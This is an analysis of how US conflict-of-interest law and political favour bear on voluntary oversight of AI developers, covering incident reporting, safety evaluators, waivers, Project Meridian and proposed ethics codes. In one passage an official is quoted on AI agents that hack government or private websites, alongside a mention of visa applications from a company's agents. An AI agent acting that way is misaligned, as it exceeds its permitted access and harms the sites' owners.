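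Now suppose the company is out of favour and has a $200 million government contract. It expects to lose the contract if officials catch it concealing an incident, but it also sees a 30% chance that they would use an honest report as a reason to cancel. A company in favour doesn't fear being punished for an honest report. It also expects officials to be lenient if they catch it concealing an incident, so getting caught would cost it only $40 million.

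| The company's standing | Expected cost of reporting | Expected cost of concealing |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | $10 million | $20 million |
| Out of favour | $70 million | $60 million |
| In favour | $10 million | $8 million |

Both the company that fears officials and the one that counts on their goodwill now save money by hiding the incident. Fear can lead to concealment in this example only because the fearful company thinks it is more likely to lose the contract if it reports honestly than if it hides the incident. If the risk after an honest report were 10%, reporting would cost $30 million and the company would report.

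Evidence from the Anthropic case concerns speech more than incident reports. Trade associations told the court that government contractors feared similar treatment without prior findings or process, and 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the measures could "chill open deliberation" about AI's risks. All supported Anthropic, so they had a reason to stress the harm. Anthropic kept disclosing incidents after the ban, which suggests that fear did not silence it, but outsiders cannot know what companies have withheld.

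The membership of the Super Intelligence Force could make companies more cautious. If the force sets up incident reporting, Michael, who treated criticism in the press as part of a security risk, will help shape it. Hegseth is also a member, and vice chair Scott Kupor directs the personnel agency that blocked Claude as soon as Trump gave the order. Employees have reason to be careful too. Trump ended his post of 14 September with a warning to "Leakers", without explaining whom he meant.

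### Suspicion of safety evaluators

Some political figures also distrust the outside experts who test AI models. When Hegseth attacked Anthropic in February, he mocked its "sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'", a movement many safety evaluators have links to. According to Eastland, these links had threatened to make third-party evaluation a "nonstarter" with Trump before he endorsed it in the accord. Sacks has dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". Some of the likely evaluators have nevertheless met with CAISI, the government's testing centre.

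Officials are right to ask about some of these links. An evaluator that depends on donors with a financial stake in Anthropic has a financial reason to judge Anthropic leniently or its rivals harshly. Membership of a movement is different from a financial interest. Someone who believes AI could cause human extinction may look harder for dangerous behaviour, but other experts can rerun her tests to see whether they get the same results. The charge of pseudoscience should also be settled by checking the methods.

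If officials instead choose evaluators based on their views, they create the bias they say they want to avoid. Evaluators who hope for government approval would learn to avoid alarming conclusions. A group that favours fast development would also have as much of a viewpoint to defend as one that favours a slowdown. Excluding everyone with links to effective altruism would shrink an already small pool of experts.

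### Evidence that favour has limits

Signing the accord did not protect companies from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which disclosed the next day that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The investigation is hard to interpret as punishment for any one of them because their relations with Trump differ widely.

Officials can still use an open investigation as leverage over a company, since they can pursue it harder or drop it. How consistently the FTC treats similar conduct when it closes the cases will be a better test of fairness. The investigation is evidence that signatories have no general immunity, but politics could still affect the outcome.

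Jay Clayton, who chairs the task force, has also rejected the idea that developers can blame their AI agents. According to MeriTalk, he said of products that hack government or private websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible." This was a statement rather than enforcement, and he did not cite a law under which a developer would have to pay. But the response he described to the visa applications from Anthropic's agents was proportionate, even though the president had publicly attacked the company.

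### Why conflict-of-interest rules miss political favour

Conflict-of-interest rules are designed to prevent private gain, but an official who punishes a company for criticising the president may gain nothing except the president's approval. Requiring him to sell shares doesn't help, because he has none. If he withdraws from the matter, the president can replace him with someone just as loyal. A cooling-off period doesn't help either if he doesn't want to work in the industry.

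A law also could not simply forbid officials to act on political views, since voters elect a president partly to carry out his. The better safeguards are constitutional protection for speech, fair procedures for excluding suppliers and a duty to give reasons that a court can check. Anthropic relied on all three. It got a preliminary order against the ban within a month and a final judgment in California after six months. Anthropic could afford to fight in two courts at once, but a smaller developer might have given in by the deadline.

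These safeguards also work much better against retaliation than against favour, because a company that officials punish has a reason to sue and can show what it lost. When officials let a company off, it has every reason to keep quiet, and its rivals and customers will seldom know enough to bring a case.

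## What conflict-of-interest law covers and leaves out

US conflict-of-interest law deals mainly with private financial gain. Its strictest rule, 18 U.S.C. 208, makes it a crime for officials to work on certain matters that affect their own finances. A wider but weaker rule covers officials who merely appear biased, and other laws limit the jobs officials can take after leaving government and the use of outside advisers. These rules suit ordinary government business such as contracts, permits and regulations, but they only partly fit a voluntary agreement with six companies.

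### The criminal statute

An official breaks section 208 only if four conditions hold:

1. She takes part in a matter personally and substantially. The text of the statute, *Acts affecting a personal financial interest*, includes advice, recommendations and investigations as well as decisions.
2. The work concerns a "particular matter", such as a contract, an application or an investigation. A policy also qualifies if it focuses on a small, identifiable class of people or companies.
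3. The matter would have a direct and predictable effect on a financial interest. *18 U.S.C. § 208*, a summary of the law for federal employees, describes this as a "close causal link". The size of the gain or loss doesn't matter.
4. She knows of the interest, and it belongs to her or to someone whose finances the law treats as hers. These are her spouse, minor child or general partner, an organisation she serves as an officer, director or employee, and anyone with whom she is negotiating or has arranged a future job.

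Taking part is enough to break the law, so prosecutors don't have to show that she favoured the company or made any money. The penalty is up to a year in prison, or up to five years if she broke the law wilfully. She can avoid the problem by withdrawing from the matter (recusal) or selling the holding (divestiture).

The second condition excludes a lot of policy work. The Office of Government Ethics (OGE), which writes the detailed rules, counts safety standards for trucks on interstate highways as a particular matter because they focus on one industry, but not a change in how all businesses calculate depreciation for tax. By this standard, reviewing Anthropic's report of an incident is clearly a particular matter, and writing standards for the accord's six signatories almost certainly is, but advising the president on whether the country needs AI laws may not be.

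The third condition is harder to apply to voluntary oversight. Work on the accord probably meets it, because the signatories have promised to write standards and act on them, so a stricter standard predictably raises their costs. But an official's lawyer could argue that a standard without legal force affects a company only if the company chooses to follow it, which makes the effect too uncertain to count. The less binding an agreement is, the weaker the case that section 208 covers the officials who work on it.

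### How many shares an official may keep

OGE's regulations (5 C.F.R. 2640) exempt small holdings of publicly traded shares. The limits apply to the combined holdings of the official, her spouse and her minor children:

| Kind of matter | Example | Most she may hold |
|---|---|---|
| Involves specific parties | Reviewing one developer's audit | $15,000 in all the parties together |
| Involves specific parties but also affects other companies | The same review, if it would also affect a rival | $25,000 in all the other companies together |
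| Applies generally to a class of companies | Standards for all frontier developers | $25,000 in any one company and $50,000 in all affected companies |

OGE raised the first of these limits from $5,000 in 2002 (Federal Register, 2002). Diversified funds are exempt without limit, so an official may own any amount of an S&P 500 index fund. The limit for funds that concentrate on one sector, such as technology, is $50,000.

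Suppose an official owns $40,000 of Nvidia shares and $20,000 of Alphabet shares, and helps to set standards for the accord's signatories, which include Nvidia and Alphabet's subsidiary Google. If the standards are a general matter, she exceeds both limits, because her Nvidia shares are worth more than $25,000 and her total of $60,000 is more than $50,000. She could meet both limits by selling $15,000 of Nvidia shares, which would leave her with $25,000 in Nvidia and $45,000 in total.

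However, any rise in the price would put her over the limit. A 30% gain, slightly less than Nvidia's on the day Jensen Huang returned, would raise her holding from $25,000 to $32,500, and she would have to sell again or withdraw.

It is also uncertain whether the general limits apply, because the government negotiated dates with six named companies, which looks more like a matter with specific parties. In that case she could keep only $15,000 of the two holdings combined and would have to sell $45,000. A colleague with $10,000 in each company could help set the standards if they are a general matter, but would be committing a crime by doing so if they involve specific parties.

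The exemptions for shares don't cover companies that aren't publicly traded, such as OpenAI and Anthropic as of October 2026. A $5,000 stake in either could therefore disqualify an official, even though she could keep $15,000 of Alphabet shares. Section 208 applies only if she knows about the stake, so she doesn't break it if a venture capital fund holds the stake and she doesn't know what the fund owns.

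Agencies can ban holdings that the general rules allow. In an example from the regulations, which Syfert reproduces, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a bank regulator, prohibits certain employees from owning shares in commercial banks. An employee who breaks that ban by buying $2,000 of bank shares can't rely on the $15,000 exemption.

### The impartiality rule and Doug Burgum

OGE's impartiality rule (5 C.F.R. 2635.502) covers ties that section 208 does not. It applies mainly when someone close to an official is a party to a matter or represents one. People and organisations that count as close include members of the official's household, relatives with whom she has a close personal relationship, organisations that employ her spouse or parent, and her own employers from the past year. If a reasonable person who knew the facts would question her impartiality, she should stay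 out of the matter unless her agency authorises her to take part, which it may do if the government's need for her outweighs the doubt.

The list leaves out some ties that most people would see as sources of bias. If her brother is an engineer at OpenAI, OpenAI is not on the list unless he represents the company in the matter. Her former employer comes off the list after a year. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, had run the government's personnel office since July 2025, so the year for his old firm, Andreessen Horowitz, had presumably ended before the force existed. Even within that year, the rule would have covered matters involving the firm, but not automatically matters involving companies it had invested in.

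Under the rule, officials who worry about "other circumstances" should follow the same procedure. Under OGE's general principles, they should also try to avoid even appearing to break ethical standards. The reach of these provisions therefore depends heavily on how broadly officials and their advisers choose to interpret them.

The case of Interior Secretary Doug Burgum shows how far the two rules can differ. He leads the administration's work on AI infrastructure, and his department manages most of the federal land where the administration wants data centres. According to ProPublica, a US Geological Survey report found that at least 91.3 million acres of the department's land could host them. Burgum met representatives of companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet more than 20 times between January and November 2025.

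Much of Burgum's wealth is in Arthur Ventures, an investment firm he co-founded. Save Our Parks, a group that campaigns for public lands, estimated that $18.1 million to $64.4 million of it was in AI companies. The estimate may be too high because the group identified these companies from their marketing, and many software companies now advertise AI. In his ethics agreement, Burgum promised to resign his positions at the firm, but he did not promise to give up his financial interests there.

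The ethics lawyers and professors ProPublica consulted thought these investments appeared acceptable under section 208. That is plausible, because promoting data centres in general is broad policy with only a remote effect on any one software company. The answer would be different if Burgum approved a permit for a company in which he had a large stake.

Cynthia Brown, an ethics lawyer at the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), argued that the appearance rules do cover Burgum's support for data centres on federal land. Richard Painter, President George W. Bush's chief ethics lawyer, said he would have insisted that Burgum stay away from such decisions. The department replied that Burgum had met his ethics obligations and that his investments did not drive his decisions.

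Brown and Painter have the better argument about what a careful official would do, but the text of the impartiality rule doesn't clearly support them. Its main clause concerns matters with specific parties, and a policy of offering land to an industry has none. They have to rely on the clause about other circumstances and on the general principles, which are hard to enforce. Breaking them is not a crime, and the usual sanction is discipline by the head of the agency. Burgum holds that position, so only the president could discipline him.

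Past interior secretaries handled similar conflicts differently. Sally Jewell, Barack Obama's second interior secretary, agreed to sell her oil and gas shares as a condition of her confirmation. David Bernhardt, in Trump's first term, had so many potential conflicts that he reportedly carried a card listing them, and he withdrew from several decisions. Burgum could have followed either example without giving up his job.

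### Waivers and David Sacks

Two kinds of waiver give an official written permission to work on a matter that section 208 would otherwise forbid. The official must disclose the interest and get the waiver in advance.

The first waiver is open to any official. The person who appointed her must find that her interest is "not so substantial" that it would be likely to affect the integrity of her work. The second waiver is only for temporary officials on advisory committees, and requires only that the government's need for their services outweigh the potential conflict. An appointing official could therefore accept a very large interest if the adviser's expertise was valuable enough.

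These temporary officials are special government employees, whom the government expects to work no more than 130 days in any 365. They may keep outside jobs and, unlike regular employees, may accept pay from other employers for time they spend on government work. Section 208 still applies to them. The arrangement lets the government consult scientists and executives who would not give up their careers for a few months' work, but their main income may come from the industry they advise on.

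David Sacks held this status as Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency while remaining a general partner at Craft Ventures, a venture capital firm. Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025) reports that he sold some technology holdings, including Amazon, Meta and xAI. Public documents showed that he and Craft still had more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI. This count doesn't show how much the investments were worth or how much each depended on AI policy.

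The White House gave Sacks waivers for his investments. The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar* quotes the cryptocurrency waiver, dated 5 March 2025, which covers "particular matters of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry". This allowed Sacks to help write rules for the whole industry, but not to work on, say, an enforcement case against one company in which he had invested, so The Lever slightly overstates its scope by calling it a blanket waiver.

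Kathleen Clark, the government ethics professor, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" and compared them to a presidential pardon issued in advance. She said they lacked rigorous analysis and were meant to let Sacks profit from his position. Sacks answered on his podcast that he had sold positions worth hundreds of millions of dollars "at a substantial cost to my net worth", and that OGE had approved his waivers and found no conflicts among his firm's investments. Friends in the technology industry, including Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, also defended him. Benioff praised his judgement and said that America's rivals were studying his every move.

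Tax law partly supports Sacks's point about cost. Regular officials who sell shares to avoid a conflict can postpone the capital gains tax, but special government employees can't. His sales are a good answer to the charge that he made no sacrifice, but they leave open whether he should have worked on policies that could raise the value of the holdings he kept.

His point about OGE is weaker because the White House has to consult the office on a waiver where practicable but doesn't need its consent. Trump had also fired its Senate-confirmed director a month before the March waiver, so the office's agreement was less reassuring than usual.

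The test for the first kind of waiver also favours very rich officials. To decide whether an interest is substantial, the appointing official may compare it with the person's total assets. A $5 million stake is 1% of a $500 million fortune and could look minor, while a $100,000 stake that makes up half of a civil servant's savings looks serious. The comparison makes sense as a way to gauge temptation, since a rich person needs the money less. But the richer official's stake is 50 times as large, and outsiders have no particular reason to judge it as a share of the official's wealth.

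#### The 130 days

Eight Democratic and independent members of Congress questioned whether Sacks still qualified as a temporary official. In a letter of 17 September 2025, the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025) calculated that he would have reached the 130-day limit on 29 May if he had worked every day since the inauguration, or on 25 July if he had worked only on business days. Craft Ventures said he was dividing his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley to stay under the limit. The White House said it counted only the days he worked as AI and crypto czar.

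Both accounts could be true. A limit of 130 days allows about two and a half days a week over a full year. If Sacks had worked half of the 167 business days before the letter, he would have used about 84 days. But under OGE's guidance, any day on which a temporary official does more than trivial work counts as a full day, wherever he works, so an hour of substantial calls from California would count as much as a day in the White House. Without a public list of his days, outsiders could not tell whether he had kept to the limit.

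Exceeding the limit wouldn't automatically have been a crime, because the status depends on how many days the government expects someone to serve. But it would have undermined the reason for the special treatment. If Sacks had become a regular employee, Craft could no longer have paid him for his government work.

Warren and Representative Melanie Stansbury had proposed a bill, the SEER Act, to tighten these rules. According to their press release, *Warren, Stansbury, Members of Congress Launch Investigation* (2025), the bill would have required OGE's agreement to Sacks's waivers, made his financial disclosure public and kept him out of more decisions affecting his investments.

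Sacks left the czar's post in March 2026 but still co-chairs the president's science council (PCAST) and is reportedly an external participant in the Super Intelligence Force. The council is an advisory committee, so if he serves on it as a special government employee, he can get the second, easier kind of waiver. His legal status on the task force is not public. If he takes part as a private citizen, section 208 doesn't apply to that work, so he needs no waiver.

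### Limits on later jobs

Another statute, 18 U.S.C. 207, restricts former officials. It mostly limits whom they may contact on an employer's behalf, and leaves them free to take the job:

- An official who worked personally and substantially on a matter with specific parties may never try to influence the government about that matter for someone else.
- For two years, the same ban applies to matters with specific parties that were pending under her responsibility in her last year, even if she didn't work on them herself.
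- Senior officials may not lobby their former agency about anything for one year. For the most senior, such as cabinet secretaries, the ban lasts two years and extends to top officials elsewhere in the government.

The one-year ban may not cover a whole department, because the Office of Government Ethics (OGE) may treat parts of a department as separate agencies. A former senior official of one part can usually lobby the others immediately. OGE revised these divisions for the Department of Health and Human Services in 2024.

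A government tester who evaluated OpenAI's models could therefore leave government and join OpenAI the next day. She could not call her old colleagues about that evaluation, but she could explain to OpenAI's staff how government testers think and help them prepare what someone else will say to the government. If she had instead helped write industry-wide standards, the lifetime ban wouldn't apply, because the matter had no specific parties. Special government employees who served fewer than 60 days in their last year in government are exempt from the one-year ban.

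While the official is still in government, section 208 applies once she starts negotiating for the job. OGE's rules on seeking employment apply slightly earlier, for example when she sends the company her CV. Neither covers an official who merely hopes for an offer, yet Tabakovic and Wollmann's study of patent examiners suggests that hope alone can affect decisions. A rule against hoping for a job would be hard to write, so a longer gap between the two jobs is the more practical remedy.

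### The president and vice president

The definitions in 18 U.S.C. 202 exclude the president and vice president from section 208, and the impartiality rule doesn't bind them either. Trump could therefore press Nvidia's board to reinstate Huang while owning millions of dollars of Nvidia shares without violating section 208.

A serious reason for excluding the president is that nobody can take his place if he withdraws from a decision, whereas he can give a cabinet secretary's decision to someone else. A law that disqualified him from foreign policy or a banking crisis because of his investments might also be unconstitutional. These reasons justify letting a president take part in decisions, but they don't explain why he must be free to own individual shares, since he could sell them and still make every decision.

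Trump must still disclose his finances, and the bribery laws apply to him. The exclusion also affects officials who work for him. Section 208 bars an aide from working on a particular matter that would affect her own Nvidia shares, but it doesn't stop her from carrying out an instruction that would raise the value of the president's shares.

### Outside advisers and Project Meridian

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 may apply when the government takes advice from a group that includes outsiders. It regulates the committee as a whole, whereas section 208 applies to each official. The agency must publish a charter, open the committee's meetings and records to the public unless an exemption applies, and justify in writing any meeting it closes. Membership must be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented", as quoted in CBS News' *Elon Musk's DOGE faces lawsuit as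 Donald Trump is inaugurated*. The agency must also prevent itself and special interests from inappropriately influencing the advice.

Project Meridian, a Pentagon study of future warfare, is a test case for how far this law reaches. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced it on 30 September 2026, the day after the accord. He named Elon Musk, former House Speaker Newt Gingrich and Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons maker Anduril, as its leaders. Emil Michael, also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, oversees the project, and MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the government, manages it.

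Obis (2026), in *Pentagon Sued Over Its Project Meridian Advisory Committee*, reports that Musk's SpaceX had received over $8 billion in defence contracts in 2026 alone and that Luckey's Anduril had secured about $25 billion. Other members include Safra Catz of Oracle and the chief executive of Axon. Three watchdog groups that sued the Pentagon say 19 of the 21 members work in the private sector. A former senior defence official said in WXXI News' *Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey's new Pentagon roles raise ethics worries* (2026) that the study could recommend fewer tanks and more of the drones and space systems that the two men's companies build.

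The Pentagon did not disclose whether it had hired Musk and Luckey as special government employees or as contractors. The answer largely determines which rules apply:

| Possible status | Section 208 | Federal Advisory Committee Act |
|---|---|---|
| Special government employee on an advisory committee | Applies, unless the Pentagon grants a waiver | Applies |
| Representative of an industry on an advisory committee | Does not apply | Applies |
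| Adviser on a panel that a contractor chooses and runs | Does not apply | Probably does not apply |

Even if both men are special government employees, section 208 might not cover most of the project. The Pentagon says the project looks 10 to 20 years ahead at every kind of warfare, which sounds like broad policy rather than a particular matter. A recommendation to buy many more military satellites would be easier to treat as a particular matter, because few companies besides SpaceX could supply them.

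The Pentagon is likely to base its defence on the last row of the table. In *Food Chemical News v. Young* (1990), the federal appeals court in Washington held that the Act did not cover a panel that a private contractor had set up to advise the Food and Drug Administration. The Pentagon has said that MITRE is responsible for the analysis and recommendations and will apply conflict-of-interest safeguards. Scott Amey of the Project On Government Oversight, one of the groups that sued, told Obis that Hegseth's memo doesn't describe the work as a contractor's study.

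The facts known so far favour Amey. Hegseth commissioned the project and named its leaders himself, his memo put Michael in charge, and the findings go to Hegseth's office, whereas in the 1990 case the contractor had chosen the experts. According to the Project on Government Oversight's *Complaint* (2026), the panel had already met at least twice, and none of its members represents concerns about the public risks and costs of relying on AI in war. Amey's group asked for a seat and got no answer.

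One former Pentagon official was less worried, telling WXXI News that recommending a policy, which Congress can reject, is very different from writing the requirements for a weapon and then bidding to build it. MITRE has also said that taking part gives companies no advantage in government purchasing, according to IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026). The official's distinction is sound, but a plan for the next 20 years could be worth more to SpaceX or Anduril than any single contract. Congress could also judge the recommendations more easily if it could see which panel members had argued for them.

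On 23 November 2026, Judge Amy Berman Jackson ordered the Pentagon to preserve the project's emails, drafts and notes. The Pentagon had argued that its promise to keep them was enough, but she saw this as a request for trust without verification, according to Defense Daily's *Project Meridian Activities 'Have Been Entirely Opaque,' Judge Says*. She had not yet decided whether the Act applies. The final recommendations are due on 28 January 2027, so they could reach Hegseth before she rules. The groups have therefore also asked her to bar the Pentagon from relying on advice the panel produces while breaking the law, as MeriTalk's *Watchdogs Sue Pentagon to Halt Project Meridian Until Legal Compliance* (2026) explains.

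The Super Intelligence Force also has outsiders, Sacks and Condoleezza Rice. In a 2005 case about Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, the same appeals court held that outsiders who attend meetings are not members of a committee unless they have a vote or a veto. Their title, "external participant," may therefore keep the force outside the Act, even if they speak at every meeting. The public doesn't know whether they have a vote.

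### The remaining gaps

Five gaps matter most for voluntary oversight of AI:

- *Friendship.* A friend's fortune is not an official's financial interest, and the impartiality rule lists relatives and members of the household but not friends. An official who dines with a chief executive every month can usually review that company's safety record the next morning.
- *Political donations.* Money for a super PAC doesn't count as the official's own interest. Trading a decision for a donation is bribery, but prosecutors have to prove the trade, and gratitude is legal.
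- *Broad policy.* Section 208 would stop an official with $30,000 of Nvidia shares from reviewing Nvidia's audit. It might not stop her from advising the president against any AI law, which could affect the shares far more.
- *Outside participants.* Private citizens who advise the government without becoming employees are outside section 208, and the government can often arrange their work so that the advisory committee law doesn't apply either.
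- *Enforcement.* The people who enforce the rules work for the president, and he can dismiss the most important of them.

The first two gaps are partly deliberate. Officials need friends and politicians need to raise money, so a criminal law against either would be unworkable. The argument for the third gap is that almost everyone with savings has a stake in broad policy. If section 208 covered broad policy, an official with a pension could hardly work on economic policy. But that argument is much weaker for a policy that mainly affects a handful of AI companies, and for an official who could easily sell her shares in them.

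Poor enforcement is the most serious gap, because it weakens the rules that do apply. Ethics officers in each agency advise officials, but they work for the agency's head. Inspectors general can investigate. The Interior Department's inspector general, for example, found that Ryan Zinke, interior secretary in Trump's first term, had improperly helped a development project in his home town. Zinke called the investigation a political attack. The president can remove inspectors general and the attorney general, whose department decides whether to prosecute.

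Prosecutions under section 208 are rare. TRAC, a research group that tracks federal court cases, lists two in fiscal year 2026 on its page *Acts affecting a personal financial interest*. The figures don't show whether the number is low because most officials obey the law, especially since ethics officers try to catch conflicts in advance, or because prosecutors seldom look for violations.

How strict the rules are in practice therefore depends heavily on the president. Painter told WXXI News that the Bush administration made everyone who joined the Defense Department sell their defence shares, and that he had never seen as many financial conflicts as in Trump's second term. Members of Congress can write letters, as Warren did, but those in the minority generally can't compel an answer. Rival companies and members of the public can't sue under section 208.

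## Conflict-of-interest rules for a voluntary oversight body

A voluntary oversight body can set stricter conflict-of-interest rules than criminal law does by requiring members to sign a code before they join. Because the heaviest penalty is usually removal, the code can cover unpaid advisory roles, donations and other ties that would be hard to write into a criminal statute.

Several US presidents have required something similar. Barack Obama's 2009 ethics pledge barred new appointees for two years from working on matters involving their former employers. But presidents can cancel these pledges. Bill Clinton and Donald Trump (in his first term) released their appointees from their pledges shortly before leaving office, and Trump cancelled Joe Biden's on his first day back in office. A code for AI oversight would last longer if Congress wrote it into law.

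### Bills in Congress

No bill in GovInfo's *Conflict of Interests*, an official index of congressional business with entries up to 9 June 2026, is aimed specifically at the holdings of officials who oversee AI. Several broader bills would cover them:

| Bill | Introduced | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| H.R. 7207 | January 2026 | The president and vice president would have to sell interests that could create a conflict |
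| S. 3827 and H.R. 7508 | February 2026 | Senior officials would report their holdings in different value ranges |
| H.R. 8544 | April 2026 | Former senior officials could not lobby for five years |
| S. 5103 | July 2026 | Officials would withdraw from matters affecting their previous employers' finances |
| H.R. 10199 | August 2026 | Senior officials, the president, members of Congress and their families could not own or trade shares |

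The last of these, the *Sell Your Stocks or Step Down Act* (2026), had one sponsor, Democratic Representative Eugene Vindman, and had only reached committee, according to LegiScan. S. 5103 is the *Stop Millionaires Using Service for Kickbacks Act* (2026), or Stop MUSK Act. A House bill with the same purpose, *H.R. 3734* (2025), had been pending since June 2025. According to congress.wiki's *Stop MUSK Act* summary, it would also cover special government employees.

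All unfinished bills lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027. The next Congress may be more receptive, since Democrats won majorities in both houses in November and have promised to investigate the administration's ties to technology companies (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

The Nation's *How Congress Is Cashing In on the AI Boom* found that the households of at least 106 members of Congress had AI investments, worth between $82.8 million and $325 million in September 2026. At least 44 of these members sat on committees that deal with AI-related issues. The House Ethics Manual defends letting members keep such assets. Congressional Research Service's *Proposals to Limit Member of Congress Financial Activities* (2026) quotes its reasoning that many executive officials regulate "in a narrow area", while a member of Congress has to vote on almost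 everything. Whether or not this justifies the rules for Congress, it is a good argument for strict rules in a body that oversees only six companies, because that body's work is narrow.

### A ban on shares

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most useful model. Its employees, their spouses and their minor children may not own shares in a company that gets 10% or more of its sales from products the FDA regulates. Staff too junior to file financial disclosures may keep small holdings, and everyone may own diversified funds.

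An AI oversight body would need to change two parts of the FDA's ban. Alphabet and Meta make most of their money from advertising, so a test based on sales of AI products might miss them. A published list of the companies covered would be clearer. The ban also exempts special government employees, so it would not cover many of the experts an AI body is likely to consult.

The law on the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telecommunications, is stricter for commissioners than for staff. Neither may own securities in a company that the FCC significantly regulates. The FCC can make exceptions for staff whose interests are minimal, if it publishes a notice, but not for commissioners.

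The best evidence that conflict-of-interest rules should cover outside experts comes from the FDA's advisory committees, which vote on whether the agency should approve drugs and devices. Genevieve Pham-Kanter's 2014 article, *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees*, examined votes from 1997 to 2011. Compared with members who had no financial ties, members with ties only to the company whose product was under review had about 1.5 times the odds of voting for it. Members who had served on an advisory board for only that company had about five times the odds.

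Members with ties to both the company and its competitors showed no such bias. Some of the others may have worked with the company because they already admired its products, so the votes don't prove that money changed anyone's mind. In AI, an adviser with equal stakes in all six signatories of the accord may have no reason to favour one of them, but she still gains if the standards for all six are weak.

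A ban should also address relatives, whom federal law only partly covers. *Democratic senators sound the alarm on Pentagon backing firms* (Egan, 2026) reports that three senators asked whether conflicts of interest affected Pentagon awards to companies linked to Donald Trump Jr. They counted more than $70 million in federal contracts for companies backed by his venture capital firm, including $45 million for the AI company Cerebras. The senators did not allege that any law was broken, and an adviser to Trump Jr. said the firm held only passive minority stakes.

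House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family influenced his decisions, according to Lau and colleagues. An oversight body can require members to declare the family holdings they know about, and can give decisions about those companies to someone else, though it can hardly order a member's adult son to sell his shares.

### Why disclosure is not enough

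Officials often answer criticism by pointing out that they disclosed their interests. Disclosure lets outsiders look for bias, but it can also make advice worse, as Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore showed in a 2005 article, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*.

In the experiment, students estimated the value of coins in several jars. They saw the jars only briefly and from a distance, so they received advice from other students who had looked more closely. All estimators earned more for accurate answers. Some advisers also earned more if their estimator was accurate, while others earned more if the estimate was high. In half of the cases with this conflict of interest, the estimators learned how their adviser was paid.

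| What the adviser was paid for | Did the estimator know? | Average advice |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate estimate | Yes | $16.48 |
| A high estimate | No | $20.16 |
| A high estimate | Yes | $24.16 |

The conflict of interest therefore raised the advised estimates by $3.68 when it was secret and by $7.68 when it was disclosed. Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. They were less accurate and earned less than estimators who did not know about it.

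Cain and his co-authors suggest that advisers who disclose a conflict of interest may exaggerate because they expect others to discount their advice, and may feel freer to mislead someone who has been warned. An official reviewing a safety test has more to lose, including her reputation, than a student in a coin-guessing experiment, so the effect could be much smaller in government.

Disclosure can also discourage conflicts of interest when people are able to avoid them. *Nothing to Declare*, a 2014 paper by Sunita Sah and Loewenstein, reported an experiment in which advisers who could choose how they were paid were more likely to reject the conflicted arrangement if they would have to disclose it. This supports requiring disclosure of interests that an official can easily give up, such as shares, but gives little reason to rely on disclosure when the official keeps the interest and continues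 to advise.

The timing of disclosure matters too. Chad Mizelle was chief of staff at the Justice Department in 2025. Common Dreams' *Glaring Financial Conflicts of Top Official Disclosed Only After Leaving Trump's DOJ*, an opinion piece by the person who requested his financial report, criticizes the department for releasing it nearly ten months after he joined the administration, when he had already left. The report listed investments of up to $250,000 in companies that the department was suing, overseeing or able to investigate. A 90-day extension and a government shutdown explain part of the delay, but by the time the report came out, readers could no longer object to anything he was working on at the department.

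Agencies could publish such records without waiting for requests. In November 2024, a Senate committee gave bipartisan approval to a bill that would have made every agency keep a database of political appointees' ethics records, according to the Office of Government Ethics' *Summary of Ethics Related Legislative Activity from the 118th Congress*.

### Waivers and recusal

Some experts will have interests they can't sell quickly, so a code needs to allow waivers. A useful waiver would name the company, the size of the interest, the task and why nobody without a conflict could do it. If the body published the waiver before the work began, outsiders could challenge that reason by suggesting someone else. David Sacks's waivers covered matters affecting a whole industry, which made it hard to judge whether the government needed him for any particular matter.

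An exception or a narrow rule can also appear to approve the conflicts it leaves out. Executive Functions' *The Senate’s Absurd Conflicts of Interest Bill* argues that a proposed cryptocurrency clause in effect "blesses" conflicts, because it would stop the president from issuing or sponsoring digital assets but leave his other interests alone. An oversight code can reduce this risk by including a general duty for members to step aside when a reasonable, informed outsider would doubt their impartiality.

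Recusal burdens an official less than a ban because she keeps both her job and her property. It works well for testers. If a team has 12 testers, two from each of six developers, and nobody tests a former employer's models, ten people can still test each company's models.

Recusal is a reasonable remedy when an official used to work for a company, but it is a poor substitute for selling shares in one. An official with Alphabet stock who leaves Google's cases to a colleague could still help Google by being hard on OpenAI. If she also withdrew from OpenAI's cases and from work on general standards, she would have almost nothing left to do.

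Somebody must also check that members follow the conflict-of-interest rules. In August 2026 the watchdog group CREW asked an inspector general to investigate Scott Kupor, now a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force. CREW's *IG must investigate OPM Director Scott Kupor’s potential financial conflicts of interest* concerns his interest in a company he was promoting as a partner in a government technology programme. CREW has not established that he broke a rule. If the task force published a list of the companies each member must avoid, outsiders could raise such questions before a decision.

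### Cooling-off periods

For many senior officials, US law's one-year ban on lobbying a former agency applies only if their salary is above a threshold. *Closing the Revolving Door*, a 2022 working paper by Joseph Kalmenovitz, Siddharth Vij and Kairong Xiao, used this threshold to test how people respond to the ban, and found an unusual number of salaries just below it in federal payroll records.

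The pattern was strongest in agencies with broad powers over well-paid industries. By one estimate, about a third of the regulators there responded to the threshold, giving up about 5% of their potential pay to avoid the ban. These regulators also issued fewer and less costly rules.

The study is good evidence that officials value the freedom to lobby soon after they leave, which the law restricts. It doesn't show that their decisions would have been better under the ban, since fewer or cheaper rules may sometimes serve the public. It also shows that people can avoid a ban based on salary by staying just under the limit, so an AI body should base its ban on the work a person does.

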